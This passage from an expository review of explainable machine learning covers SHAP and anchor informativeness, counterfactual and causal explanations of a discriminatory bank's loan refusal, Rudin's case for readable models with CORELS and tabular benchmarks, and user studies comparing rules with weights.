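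Günther and colleagues turn this worry into a general test. Suppose the recipient of an explanation knows what kind of model it is, such as a decision tree, and knows the output for one case. Many trees fit that output. Let F₁ be the set of all of them, and F₂ the smaller set of those for which the explanation would also be valid. Now draw a random sample of other cases. The explanation is informative if, with some positive probability, it rules out a pattern of predictions on the sample that the output alone had left open:

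P( F₂ allows fewer patterns of predictions on the sample than F₁ ) > 0

This is a low bar, since ruling out a single pattern is enough. Their results for decision trees, assuming continuous features and data that could fall anywhere, are:

| Explanation | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP scores | uninformative | informative |
| Anchor with precision below 1 | uninformative | informative |
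| Anchor with precision of exactly 1 | informative | informative |

The proof for SHAP works because SHAP scores depend only on the overall average and on inputs that share at least one exact feature value with the case. A random sample of continuous data almost never contains such an input, so a deep enough tree can make any predictions on the sample and still be adjusted elsewhere to produce the required scores. But a tree with at most K levels of questions has no more than 2^K possible outputs, and a large sample can use all of them and leave none free to adjust. Having many explanations does not help, because the negative results hold for any finite number of cases.

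One of their examples partly supports SHAP's defenders. If a model simply adds up a separate contribution from each feature, SHAP recovers each contribution exactly, minus its average. The problem in the two-feature example arises because x₁ switches x₂ on and off, which cannot happen in an additive model. But even in an additive model, SHAP is uninformative if a feature's contribution can change by any amount as its value changes. For example, we could not infer anything about the contribution of an income of 51,000 from that of 50,000.

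Günther and colleagues accept such explanations as aids to debugging and exploration. Real models also have limited depth. But the recipient has to know the limit, and a refusal letter is unlikely to mention it.

### What follows for rules

The theorems give rules no automatic advantage over scores. An anchor with 95 per cent precision does not show where its exceptions are, although it appears to describe a whole region of similar cases. If the tree is complicated enough, every case in a given sample could be an exception.

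This is a strict standard. A precision of 95 per cent is still worth knowing, but it does not make an explanation "informative" under this definition, which covers only what a recipient can exclude with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave weaker, probabilistic conclusions to future work.

A rule with no exceptions passes the test however complicated the model is, because it identifies a region where the decision is known. Sampling cannot establish that a rule has no exceptions, so in practice the test favours the proofs behind abductive explanations. But those explanations need to use ranges of values. If an explanation fixes an applicant's income at exactly 31,250, the guarantee covers almost nobody else. A proof that the bank refuses everyone with an income below 32,000 would be informative to other applicants. Marques-Silva notes that logical explanations can use such comparisons as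 well as exact values.

Other explanations can also have this advantage if they state where they hold. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) propose attaching a short card to each explanation. In their example, a decision tree trained on German credit data refuses a loan to an applicant without savings. According to the card, the applicant should open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks. Any larger sum will also do, provided the applicant does not open a checking account, and housing and other credits make no difference. The card also includes a warning that a change of job or in the number of dependants might alter the decision.

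For SHAP, the cards show several explanations, how stable they are, and whether the scores are connected to the prediction. The scores are connected to it only when features do not interact strongly, so a card for the two-feature model would need a warning not to rely on its scores.

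## What does a causal explanation add?

Proofs and SHAP scores cannot determine whether the Old Boys' Club Bank refused Alice because of her gender or her credit. Both methods depend only on which inputs go with which outputs, and in her case those pairings don't distinguish her gender from her credit. A causal explanation also uses a description of how one thing brings about another, such as the sequence of steps the bank follows.

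### Causes of the output and causes of the outcome

People often confuse the causes of a model's output with the causes of the outcome it predicts. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) mentions someone who believes that being a Capricorn makes a person more trustworthy. If a lender's model worked this way, an applicant's birthday would be a cause of a high score, even though it doesn't make anyone more likely to repay a loan.

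Anyone who can run the model can answer the first question by changing the birthday, keeping the other inputs the same and running the model again. Experiments on people are much harder, and changing one fact about a person often changes others. A raise tends to increase savings, but typing a higher salary into a form does not change the savings box. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) reports an argument based on this difference. According to the argument, the common version of SHAP, which fills in missing features independently, already gives a causal answer if the aim is only to explain the algorithm, because the algorithm's inputs are separate from the real features they describe.

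### Counterfactual explanations

Suppose a lender refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000 and adds that it would have approved the loan at £45,000. Wachter and colleagues call this a counterfactual explanation: a changed input, as close as possible to the real one, that would have received a different decision. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, write the search as an optimisation problem. If f is the model and x the applicant, the program looks for the x′ that achieves

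minimum dist(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x) and x′ being plausible

The plausibility condition is optional and excludes inputs unlike any real applicant.

Which change to an applicant's circumstances counts as the smallest depends on how one measures distance. In an example from Karimi and colleagues, a model approves a loan if the applicant's salary plus five times their bank balance reaches 225,000 dollars. An applicant with a salary of 75,000 and a balance of 25,000 is 25,000 short. Raising the salary to 100,000 or the balance to 30,000 would be enough. In dollars, the balance change is smaller. But if salaries typically vary by 50,000 and balances by 5,000, the salary change is smaller relative to that variation.

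Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several counterfactuals, since the closest one may involve something the person cannot change. They want these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, without anyone having to disclose how the model works. The EU's highest court has since mentioned explanations of this kind as a possible way to inform people about automated decisions.

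At the Old Boys' Club Bank, Bob's counterfactual is a man with good credit. Alice's is also a man with good credit, but he differs from her in both gender and credit, so the counterfactual does not show which of the two the bank cared about. A woman with good credit would learn that the bank would have approved her if she were a man, which is useful evidence of discrimination.

Some programs consider only changes that a person could make, so they never suggest a different gender or a lower age. With this restriction, the search finds nothing for Alice, because the bank lends only to men. If the bank merely held women to a higher standard, the program would recommend improving her credit but would not mention her gender. Urbaniak and colleagues argue that such restrictions help applicants satisfy the existing system but hide what is wrong with it. They would keep the restrictions out of the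 search for causes and add advice as a separate step.

### Why advice needs a causal model

A counterfactual explanation keeps every other input the same, but a person who follows it as advice may not be able to. Karimi and colleagues suppose that people save 30 per cent of their salary, so the applicant's balance is

balance = 0.3 × salary + other savings

One can then predict the effect of a raise in three steps:

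1. Work out the other savings from the applicant's present situation: 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500.
2. Replace the salary with a new one, such as 85,000.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on it. The new balance is 28,000, and 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000.

A raise of 10,000 is therefore enough, rather than the 25,000 given in the counterfactual explanation. Advice can also fail to change the outcome. Karimi and colleagues imagine a farming team whose model recommends moving the rice paddy to higher ground to improve the yield. Higher ground is colder, so the move may leave the predicted yield unchanged.

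They prove that changing only the features named in a counterfactual explanation is guaranteed to work, in general, only if those features do not affect any others. They instead search for the easiest set of actions whose consequences, calculated as above, include the desired decision. This requires the correct equations and no hidden common causes. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) uses a probabilistic approach when the equations are uncertain. The advice also assumes that the lender will still use the same model when the person applies again.

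Even advice that changes the decision may not change the outcome the lender cares about. If the applicant borrows 5,000 dollars from a relative and puts it in the bank, the model will approve the loan, but the applicant is no better able to repay it.

### The cause of Alice's refusal

Alice's question about her own refusal is what philosophers call a question of actual causation. Urbaniak and colleagues give a standard example in which somebody poisons and stabs Jim, and the stabbing kills him before the poison can act. If either the poisoning or the stabbing had not happened, the other would still have killed him. Under the usual "but for" test, neither therefore counts as a cause of his death, although the stabbing plainly killed him.

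Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition that can handle such cases, and Halpern revised it in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). In plain terms, a fact is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The fact and the outcome both really occurred.
2. For some choice of other variables (possibly none), changing the fact while holding those variables at their real values changes the outcome.
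3. If the fact combines several features, no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

*A Dynamical View of the Question of Why* (2024) notes that the second condition is the crucial one. For Alice, the variable to hold fixed is "failed a credit check", whose actual value is "no" because she never had a check.

| Change | Held at its real value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Woman to man | nothing | refused (fails the credit check) |
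| Woman to man | no failed check | granted |
| Bad credit to good | nothing | refused (woman) |
| Bad credit to good | no failed check | refused (woman) |
| Both | nothing | granted |

The second row shows that her gender is an actual cause of the refusal. Her credit is not, because the bank's last step refuses every woman, whichever variables we hold fixed. Changing both her gender and her credit would also get her the loan, but the third condition rules out the pair as a cause because her gender passes the test alone.

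In Bob's case, Halpern's definition gives the same result as the simpler test. His credit is the cause and his gender is not, because no woman gets a loan, no matter what we hold fixed.

The rival bank turns Alice away at the credit check, so the conclusion there is the opposite, that her credit caused the refusal and her gender did not. If we hold the variable "turned away as a woman" at its actual value, "no", and change her credit to good, she gets the loan. Changing her gender would not get her the loan, because she has already failed the credit check. Both banks make the same decision about every applicant, so no method that uses only inputs and outputs can reach either conclusion.

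A trace of each bank's steps would also distinguish the two banks, but unlike Halpern's test, it doesn't check whether each step made a difference.

### How firm is the verdict?

The test holds the absence of a failed check fixed to isolate one route from gender to the decision. Being a man makes a loan possible but also exposes the applicant to a credit check, and unless these effects are separated, one hides the other. This is the reply to the objection that the test relies on an impossible applicant, since a man with bad credit always fails the bank's check. Urbaniak and colleagues add that a different theory of causation, which follows the process that actually produced the outcome, leads to the same conclusion, because Alice's credit could affect the decision only through a failed check and there was none.

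The choice of variables is a more serious difficulty. If the model contains only gender, credit and the decision, Halpern's definition makes Alice's two features a joint cause, and the tie returns. The tie can return even when the model includes the check. Suppose the bank still checks only men, but records passes instead of failures and lends to anyone with a pass. If Alice were a man, she would still have no pass, whether the bank checked her bad credit or we held "no pass" fixed. Gender alone no longer counts as a cause, though the bank treats her exactly as before. The verdict against the original bank therefore depends on its rule being about failed checks, so anyone applying the test should take the variables from the bank's actual procedure.

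Philosophers and computer scientists also disagree about the definition. In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021), Sander Beckers counts dozens of papers that try to improve on Pearl's account and compares twelve formal definitions of his own, one of which is equivalent to Halpern's. The finding about Alice's gender does not depend on which of the three Halpern-Pearl versions one uses, because Halpern proved that any single feature in a cause under his strict 2015 version is also a cause under the two earlier ones.

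### Degree of responsibility

Actual causation is all or nothing, but people often want to know how much a factor contributed. In 2004, Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed a degree of responsibility for each cause:

responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other variables that must be changed from their actual values before the outcome depends on the variable in question. If three people vote unanimously for a proposal that needs two votes, one other vote has to change before any single vote is decisive, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/2. Alice's gender has a responsibility of 1 because the test changes no other variable from its actual value. Her credit is not a cause, so its responsibility is 0.

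According to Urbaniak and colleagues, in a 2010 experiment this measure was better than competing models at predicting how people divide responsibility. They also cite researchers who applied the measure to database queries, found its rankings unintuitive and replaced it.

### Causal SHAP

*Causal Shapley Values* keeps the Shapley formula but changes how the missing features are filled in. When the software fixes a feature, it recalculates the features that depend on it and leaves its causes alone:

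v(S) = average output after an intervention that sets the features in S to their values in the case

For the moving company that hires every man, conditional filling split the credit between gender and lifting ability. Causal SHAP gives gender the full 0.10 and lifting ability zero, on the assumption that lifting ability does not affect gender.

A causal explanation can also detect indirect effects. Suppose a bank never asks about gender but refuses everyone with gaps in their work history. Half the applicants are women, and their gender causes all of them to have gaps, while no man has any. For a refused woman, independent filling gives work history a score of −1/2 and gender a score of 0. Causal SHAP gives each −1/4 because it also counts gender's effect on work history, which occurred before the application reached the model.

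Causal SHAP leaves Alice's scores tied at −1/8, because neither gender nor credit affects the other at the Old Boys' Club Bank. Urbaniak and colleagues added "failed a credit check" as a third feature in a version of the bank with some randomness. Alice's credit then scored 0.176 and her gender 0.097, in absolute value. Bob's scores were undefined, because the calculation needed the model's output for someone who had good credit and had failed the check.

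### Probabilistic causal impact

Urbaniak and colleagues' own method, probabilistic causal impact (PCI), replaces the search for one suitable set of variables to hold with an average over many. For a yes-or-no decision, it works as follows:

1. Draw values for any chance events in the causal model.
2. Choose at random some features to change and some other variables to hold at their real values.
3. Run the model once with the chosen features at their real values and once with them changed, keeping the chance events the same.
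4. Count a success if the first run gives the real decision and the second gives a different one.
5. Repeat many times. A feature scores higher the more often changes that include it succeed.

They tested the method on the randomised bank, which checks 20 per cent of women and 90 per cent of men, and refuses everyone it does not check. A man who fails the check still gets a loan 5 per cent of the time, and a woman who passes is refused 10 per cent of the time. The SHAP scores here are for the probability of refusal.

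| Method | Alice: gender | Alice: credit | Bob: gender | Bob: credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP and causal SHAP, two features | 0.107 | 0.174 | −0.107 | 0.343 |
| PCI, nothing held fixed | 0.210 | 0.240 | 0.038 | 0.228 |
| PCI, sometimes holding "failed check" | 0.263 | 0.199 | 0.019 | 0.119 |

Alice's gender ranks above her credit only in the last row. Holding the failed check at its real value produces this ranking, and it also changed the result in Halpern's test.

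Her credit still gets a substantial score. Urbaniak and colleagues defend this because the bank does check some women's credit, so hers might have mattered. But with the same settings, her credit gets two-thirds of her gender's score even at the original bank, which never checks women's credit. The credit score comes entirely from runs that change both features at once. If the program changes only one feature at a time, her credit gets a score of zero, in line with Halpern's verdict. Users choose this setting, so anyone who reports a PCI score should also report how many features the program could change together.

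### How well does it work?

Urbaniak and colleagues first checked PCI on an artificial model with known causes. Some variables simply added to the outcome, two competed so that only the larger counted, one had an effect only when another opened a gate, and one had no effect. PCI passed all ten of the checks they reported, including giving the gated variable almost no score when the gate was closed. They had considered twelve checks but set aside two whose results did not clear their threshold for sampling noise, so ten out of twelve is a fairer summary.

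A second test measured speed. In a classic puzzle, Sally and Billy both throw stones at a bottle, and Sally's arrives first. The researchers combined many copies of this puzzle into one model and asked which thrower was responsible in each. An exact search has to try every combination of causes and held variables. With four copies, or 17 variables, there were 65,025 combinations, and the search failed to finish within the 60-minute limit. PCI reached between 73 and 145 variables, depending on its settings, and at around 60 it was still right more than 85 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The puzzle suits sampling unusually well, since each copy can be solved separately and many different choices of held variables reveal the same cause.

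They also ran PCI on a working model that estimates house prices, trained on millions of data points. A batch of 50 properties took about an hour. SHAP assigned most of the attribution to a few variables that depend on many others, while PCI spread it more widely. Nobody knows the correct attribution for this model, so the test shows that PCI can run at this scale but not that its attributions are right.

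Some of SHAP's failures in the comparison come from judging it on what causes an outcome, when it measures how each input contributes to a model's prediction. In one example, a signal X affects M, which affects Y. Urbaniak and colleagues train a model to predict X from M and Y, and fault SHAP for giving M a score of 0.219 when M does not cause X. Causal SHAP gives M 0.357, and PCI gives it zero. PCI is right that M does not cause X, but the model does use M to predict X, so SHAP's score is a reasonable account of the model.

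### Where the causal model comes from

All these methods need someone to supply a causal model. For the Old Boys' Club Bank, the written procedure can serve as that model. Anyone who has a neural network's parameters also knows its calculations in full, but the network may have no part that corresponds to "failed a credit check". Researchers can change values inside a network, including a language model, and observe the effect, but they first have to find out what those values represent.

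A causal model of the world is harder to obtain. For the house-price model, the researchers worked with experts in the field to draw the causal links by hand, then added more where the data contradicted their first version. A simplified version for New York has 25 variables and 99 links. Data can rule out a model but often cannot determine which of several is right, as with the Old Boys' Club Bank and its rival.

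PCI's scores do not reveal a mistake in the causal model, because the program calculates every "what if" from that same model. Sampling can also take as long as an exact search if only one choice of variables to hold fixed reveals a cause, because the program has to find that choice by chance.

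## Can readable models replace black boxes?

The bank's refusal of Alice is hard to explain partly because outsiders have to reconstruct what the bank did. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that when a decision matters, an organisation should use a model that people can read, such as a short list of rules, so that nobody has to reconstruct it.

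### Rudin's argument

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. She argues that this model must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the black box could replace it. Readers cannot tell which cases those are.

An imitation of a model may match its outputs but use different factors. For example, age and criminal history are correlated with race in American court records, so if a model predicts arrests using only age and criminal history, an imitation of it might predict them accurately using race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made the mistake of treating an imitation's factors as the model's own in its analysis of COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend.

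Rudin's next premise is that mistakes in courts, hospitals and banks have serious consequences, and that black boxes make them harder to catch. COMPAS does not factor in how serious the current charge is. Judges are supposed to consider that themselves, but she suspects many don't know it is missing. The score also depends on more than 130 answers. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of them, more than half of the forms will contain an error.

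Finally, she calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate. When the features are meaningful, as in a table of loan applicants, she finds that simple and complex models often perform about equally well. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Readable models helped her team find errors in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. She had not yet found a high-stakes problem that needed a black box.

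The first premise is true of imitations but not of every explanation, since a logical explanation comes with a proof that it holds for every input. A logical explanation can still leave things out, as "bad credit" did in Alice's case, while a model that people can read in full has no such gaps.

### How CORELS finds the best rule list

A rule list tries its rules in order, and the first one that applies decides the case. Most programs that learn rules add them one at a time, taking whichever looks best at the moment, so nobody knows whether a better list exists. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, present an algorithm called CORELS that settles the question. It looks for the list with the lowest value of

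R(list) = share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

The number λ is the penalty for each rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error rate by more than one percentage point.

Trying every list would take far too long. With 122 possible conditions, there are about 25 billion lists of five rules. CORELS starts with an empty list, extends it one rule at a time, and works out the lowest value of R that any extension could reach:

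bound = share of cases that the rules so far get wrong + λ × number of rules so far

Suppose the Old Boys' Club Bank runs CORELS on its past decisions, with λ set to 0.01, one feature per rule and the four kinds of applicant equally common. A list that refuses everybody has no rules and gets a quarter of the cases wrong, so R is 0.25. The list "if a woman, refuse; otherwise, if bad credit, refuse; otherwise, grant" has two rules and makes no mistakes, so R is 0.02.

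Some lists begin with a rule for people with good credit. The bank lent to the men in this group and refused the women, so the rule gets a quarter of all cases wrong whichever outcome it predicts. Later rules cannot correct these mistakes, because the first rule that applies is final. Every list that begins this way therefore has an R of at least 0.26, and CORELS discards them all without examining them.

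Other bounds shorten the search further:

- Some list with no rules gets at most half the cases wrong, so a list with more than 1/(2λ) rules cannot be the best.
- Each rule must correctly decide at least a share λ of the cases, or the list would do at least as well without it.
- If several lists use the same conditions in different orders, CORELS extends only the best of them.
- If two people have identical features but different outcomes, any list must be wrong about one of them, so CORELS can add that error to the bound in advance.

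The search ends when no unexamined list could beat the best one found. This proves that the list is optimal, but only for the training cases and the conditions that someone supplied. The proof does not guarantee accuracy on new cases, and other lists may be equally good. In the bank example, the list that checks credit first also has an R of 0.02.

That tie matters less than the earlier ones. Whichever list the bank adopts becomes its procedure, so the first rule that applies to an applicant decides the case. The list would explain any refusal Alice receives after that, but not the one she has already had.

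### A rule list for predicting new charges

Angelino and colleagues applied CORELS to the records of 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, whom the authorities had assessed with COMPAS. The task was to predict who would face a new criminal charge within two years. They divided the data into ten parts and ran CORELS ten times, each time testing the list on the part it had not used. With λ at 0.005, seven of the ten runs produced this list or a close variant:

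1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three earlier offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

| Method | Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| CORELS rule lists | age, sex, earlier offences | 66.5% |
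| COMPAS | answers to more than 130 questions | 66.0% |
| Always predicting no new charge | none | 54% |

The difference between the first two rows is well within the variation between test sets. Matching a commercial product with three rules is remarkable, but neither model is very accurate. The comparison favours CORELS a little, since it learned from the same county's records, while experts designed COMPAS by hand. Rudin says COMPAS would probably be readable if its owner published it, which would make it a black box only because it is secret. A better test of her claim comes from Angelino and colleagues, who found no significant difference in accuracy between CORELS and eight other algorithms, including random forests.

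### Optimal trees and additive models

Every rule list is a decision tree, but trees can branch in more ways, so the best tree is harder to find. The program GOSDT searches for provably optimal trees using bounds like those in CORELS. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 kinds of readable model on 216 data sets. It reports that methods that look for the simplest possible model take significantly longer to train, which it calls an "interpretability tax".

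An additive model has no rules. It gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

score = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Credit scorecards are additive models. A loan officer can look up exactly how many points an applicant's income added to the score. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), from Microsoft Research, learns a curve for each feature from data. Some additive models also include terms for pairs of features. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that these terms can make the models substantially more accurate. The survey also notes that additive models are readable only if they are simple enough, and a model with 50 curves is hard to read.

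A scorecard could reproduce the Old Boys' Club Bank's decisions by giving applicants one point for being a man and one for good credit, then approving anyone with two points. Alice would score zero, so both her sex and her credit would have counted against her. The scorecard is the third readable model that makes the same decisions, and each model gives a different true account of why she was refused.

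### Why a readable model is likely to exist

Rudin's theoretical argument concerns the Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. It contains every model that is nearly as accurate as the best one:

Rashomon set = all models f with error(f) ≤ lowest error + ε

ε is the loss of accuracy that someone will accept. Limited data cannot single out one model, so the set may be large. Rudin argues that if the set contains many models that behave differently, a simpler function can probably approximate at least one of them well, so the set probably contains a simple model too. Her evidence is that very different algorithms often perform about equally well on the same data, as they did in Broward County.

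She presents this as a reason to look for a readable model, but it does not prove that one exists, because a large set could consist entirely of complicated models. For rule lists, at least, researchers can check what the set contains, because *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) extends CORELS to find every list in it.

Rudin considers it an advantage to have many good models, since experts can choose the one that makes most sense to them. But models with the same overall accuracy may lead a bank to refuse different applicants. A refused applicant could reasonably ask why the bank chose the model it did, and the model itself would not show the reason.

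### What current benchmarks show

Rudin wrote before tabular foundation models arrived. These are large neural networks trained in advance, often on millions of artificial tables. Such a network takes a bank's past cases as part of its input and predicts the outcome of the next one without further training. It is especially hard to read because each prediction depends on both the network and all the past cases it was given.

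The *TabArena* benchmark (2025) compares methods on 51 data sets, 38 for sorting cases into classes and 13 for predicting a number. It rates methods by Elo, the system used for chess players. A lead of 400 points means a method should win about ten times out of eleven (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). Elo doesn't show how large the wins are, so TabArena also reports how much lower the best method's error is on each data set, on average. The following results come from *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026). All the methods except Kumo-Tabular, a foundation model, were tuned and combined from several versions.

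| Method | Classes: Elo | Best method's error is lower by | Numbers: Elo | Best method's error is lower by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 1,070 | 32% | 435 | 39% |
| EBM | 1,302 | 22% | 1,150 | 16% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1,400 | 19% | 1,521 | 10% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,416 | 19% | 1,515 | 11% |
| Kumo-Tabular | 1,920 | 6% | 2,395 | 1% |

In classification tasks, such as deciding whom to lend to, EBM performs almost as well as boosted trees. LightGBM should beat it on about two data sets in three, but usually not by much. The foundation model is well ahead of both. This lead is recent. In June 2025, the top method on TabArena was 277 points above EBM overall, and by the end of October 2026 the gap was 703.

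Even small gains in accuracy can prevent many mistakes. *TabTune* (2025) reports that foundation models are typically 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than boosted trees, while *Light-Weight Benchmarks Reveal the Hidden Hardware Cost of Zero-Shot Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) found gains of usually less than 1 point on four data sets. With a gain of 2 points, a lender that handles 100,000 applications a year would make 2,000 fewer mistakes, some of which would have been refusing people who would have repaid.

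On some problems, a readable model still costs nothing. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested models on a health survey. EBM scored 0.8430, compared with 0.8439 for CatBoost and 0.8440 for a foundation model called TabICL, and the study found the differences too small to matter. EBM took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, while TabICL needed more than 19 minutes. (TabICL is an older foundation model, and it ranks far below Kumo-Tabular on TabArena.)

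Rudin could also object that benchmarks use fixed data, so their scores don't reflect how readable models help people find errors in that data. The objection is fair, though it is hard to say how much correcting those errors usually helps.

Her claim that accuracy and readability need not conflict is still true, but we can no longer safely assume that algorithms perform about equally on tabular data. There is also less evidence for very short models. TabArena's results include no single trees or rule lists, and Billa and colleagues did not test any black boxes. They found that most readable methods performed similarly at sorting cases into two classes, with EBM slightly ahead.

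Rudin proposed two regulations. The stronger would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. The weaker would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The recent results support the weaker one, because the accuracy lost by using a readable model now varies so much between problems that someone has to measure it.

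### Images, language and long lists

Short rule lists don't work for photographs, because a rule about a single pixel would mean nothing. Rudin instead proposes a neural network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. It might label a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because the bird's head, throat and feathers resemble those of known sparrows. The label depends on a weighted sum of these similarities. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on. They are only partly readable, though, because a person can see which two heads the network matched but not which features made them match.

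Black boxes are even harder to replace in language tasks. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, objects that Rudin assumed organisations could choose between a black box and a readable model, and that large language models have removed this choice in many fields: "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree." That is true of drafting a letter, but less clearly true of deciding who gets a benefit. Leonelli himself proposes using a language model only to extract facts from an application, and a readable probabilistic model for the reasoning. The extraction would still be opaque, which he regards as an unsolved problem.

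Length is a problem even for tables. With λ at 0.005, the bound on length allows a list of up to 100 rules, and few people could keep that many in mind. Even short rules can be difficult. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) found in *Rules or Weights?* that they were harder to recall than to read. Rudin suggests that a large model can still give short reasons. A lender might have hundreds of rules, each sufficient for refusal, and show each applicant one that applies, such as a recent missed payment together with a high share of missed payments. The reason would be exact, but if several rules applied, the lender could pick the one least embarrassing to itself, and Alice might again hear only about her credit.

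Defenders of black boxes can also reply that an imperfect imitation is still informative. LIME's approximations revealed that a text classifier relied on message headers, and the engineers did not need every explanation to be right to learn this. Rudin accepts that such methods can show trends in a model's predictions, but would call their results "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. For debugging, the disagreement is mostly about the name. It matters more to a defendant, who gets one explanation and cannot check it.

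### Readable and unfair

A readable model can still be unfair. The first rule in the Broward County list predicts a new charge for every man aged 18 to 20 but not for a woman of the same age with the same record. Anyone can see this and object to it, which is an advantage over a secret score.

The list also has a racial disparity that nobody could find by reading it. Angelino and colleagues report that CORELS and COMPAS both wrongly predicted new charges much more often for black people than for white people. None of the lists uses race, even when CORELS had the option, but black people in the data were younger and had more earlier offences on average (4.4 compared with 2.6). Finding the disparity requires counting the errors for each group, as with a black box.

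## Which explanations help people judge an AI's advice?

People can misremember or misapply even a short rule, or follow it when it is wrong. Researchers therefore test explanations on people, usually paid online participants who judge loans, house prices or factual claims with an AI's help. The results conflict, partly because the experiments measure different things.

### What the experiments measure

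Suppose loan officers see a program's advice on each applicant, with an explanation. Researchers could test the explanation in five ways.

| Measure | What an officer would do |
|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Predict the program's decision on a new applicant |
| Counterfactual simulation | Find a change to an applicant that would reverse the program's decision |
| Decision accuracy | Lend to people who will repay and refuse people who won't |
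| Reliance | Follow the program when it is right and override it when it is wrong |
| Self-reported trust | Rate their trust in the program, often on a scale of one to five |

An officer could pass the first two tests and fail the third. An officer who knows that the program refuses every woman can predict each of those refusals, but still doesn't know which women would repay a loan.

Decision accuracy can also mislead, because it combines two kinds of success. For a yes-or-no decision,

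accuracy = a × (share of right advice that people follow) + (1 − a) × (share of wrong advice that people override)

where a is the share of the advice that is right. If a is 75 per cent, a person who follows every piece of advice without reading it is 75 per cent accurate. An explanation that made people follow right and wrong advice more often, by the same amount, would raise their accuracy whenever the AI was right more than half the time. To find out whether people's trust is warranted, researchers have to report the two shares separately.

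Self-reported trust is the weakest evidence of the five. A high rating does not show that a person would act on the advice or that the advice deserves trust. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, add that trust ratings are unreliable and open to bias, and that people misinterpret the scale items. The researchers preferred to record how often people let the AI decide.

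Ratings do have some connection with behaviour. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, had 208 people decide whether to use an AI's verdicts on factual claims. Those who reported more trust used the verdicts more often, but differences in trust accounted for only 18 per cent of the variation. They also relied less on the evidence behind the verdicts, so a higher rating partly meant less checking. (The paper also reports negative correlations between trust and use of the verdicts within each of its three groups, which is hard to reconcile with a positive one overall.)

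### Rules against weights

Early comparisons of rules with weights, such as LIME's coefficients, had conflicting results. According to a summary by Bin Rawshan and colleagues, the 2018 study that introduced Anchors found that rules helped people predict a model's output more precisely and with less effort, in at least some tasks. In 2020, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal found that LIME helped more than rules did, but that neither had a clear advantage when people had to predict the effect of a change. Another large comparison favoured decision trees over logistic regression, a kind of weighted sum.

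Bin Rawshan and colleagues then ran their own comparison, with 340 people and, by their count, 27,600 trials. They trained one small neural network to sort wines by quality and another to classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous, each using six features. Participants saw the outputs only as "Type 1" and "Type 2", so knowing about wine or mushrooms helped them little.

One group received a linear model that imitated the network. They multiplied each feature by a fixed weight and added the results, and the sign of the total gave the answer. A second group received rules in a small decision tree that also imitated the network. A third group saw one or the other at random. The researchers chose cases so that each imitation agreed with the network 90 per cent of the time, making the two equally faithful to it.

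Participants first predicted the network's output in 40 trials and learned the correct answer after each one. In another 40 trials, they tried to reverse the output by changing a single feature. The explanation was visible in some trials and hidden in others, when people had to rely on memory. These were the significant differences between rules and weights:

| Task | Correct with rules | Correct with weights |
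|---|---|---|
| Predict the output, mushrooms, explanation visible | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| Predict the output, wine, explanation hidden | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Reverse the output, wine | 26.8% | 43.6% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent in the first two rows. The wine data were closer to linear than the mushroom data, so a weighted sum suited the wine task and a tree suited the mushroom task. Bin Rawshan and colleagues point out that the mushroom tree was also slightly smaller than the wine tree, which may explain part of the advantage.

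Memory also affected how well people used the rules. When they had to recall the rules instead of seeing them, their accuracy at predicting the output fell from 78.7 to 63.9 per cent for mushrooms and from 74.8 to 63.9 per cent for wine. Hiding the weights made no significant difference. The advantage of weights in predicting wine quality appeared when people worked from memory, so how well each form suited the data cannot fully explain it.

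Reversing an output was harder than predicting one, whichever explanation people had. The researchers also excluded another 300 people who failed a short test of whether they understood the explanations, a test that a bank's customers would not take before receiving a refusal letter.

### How people use rules and weights

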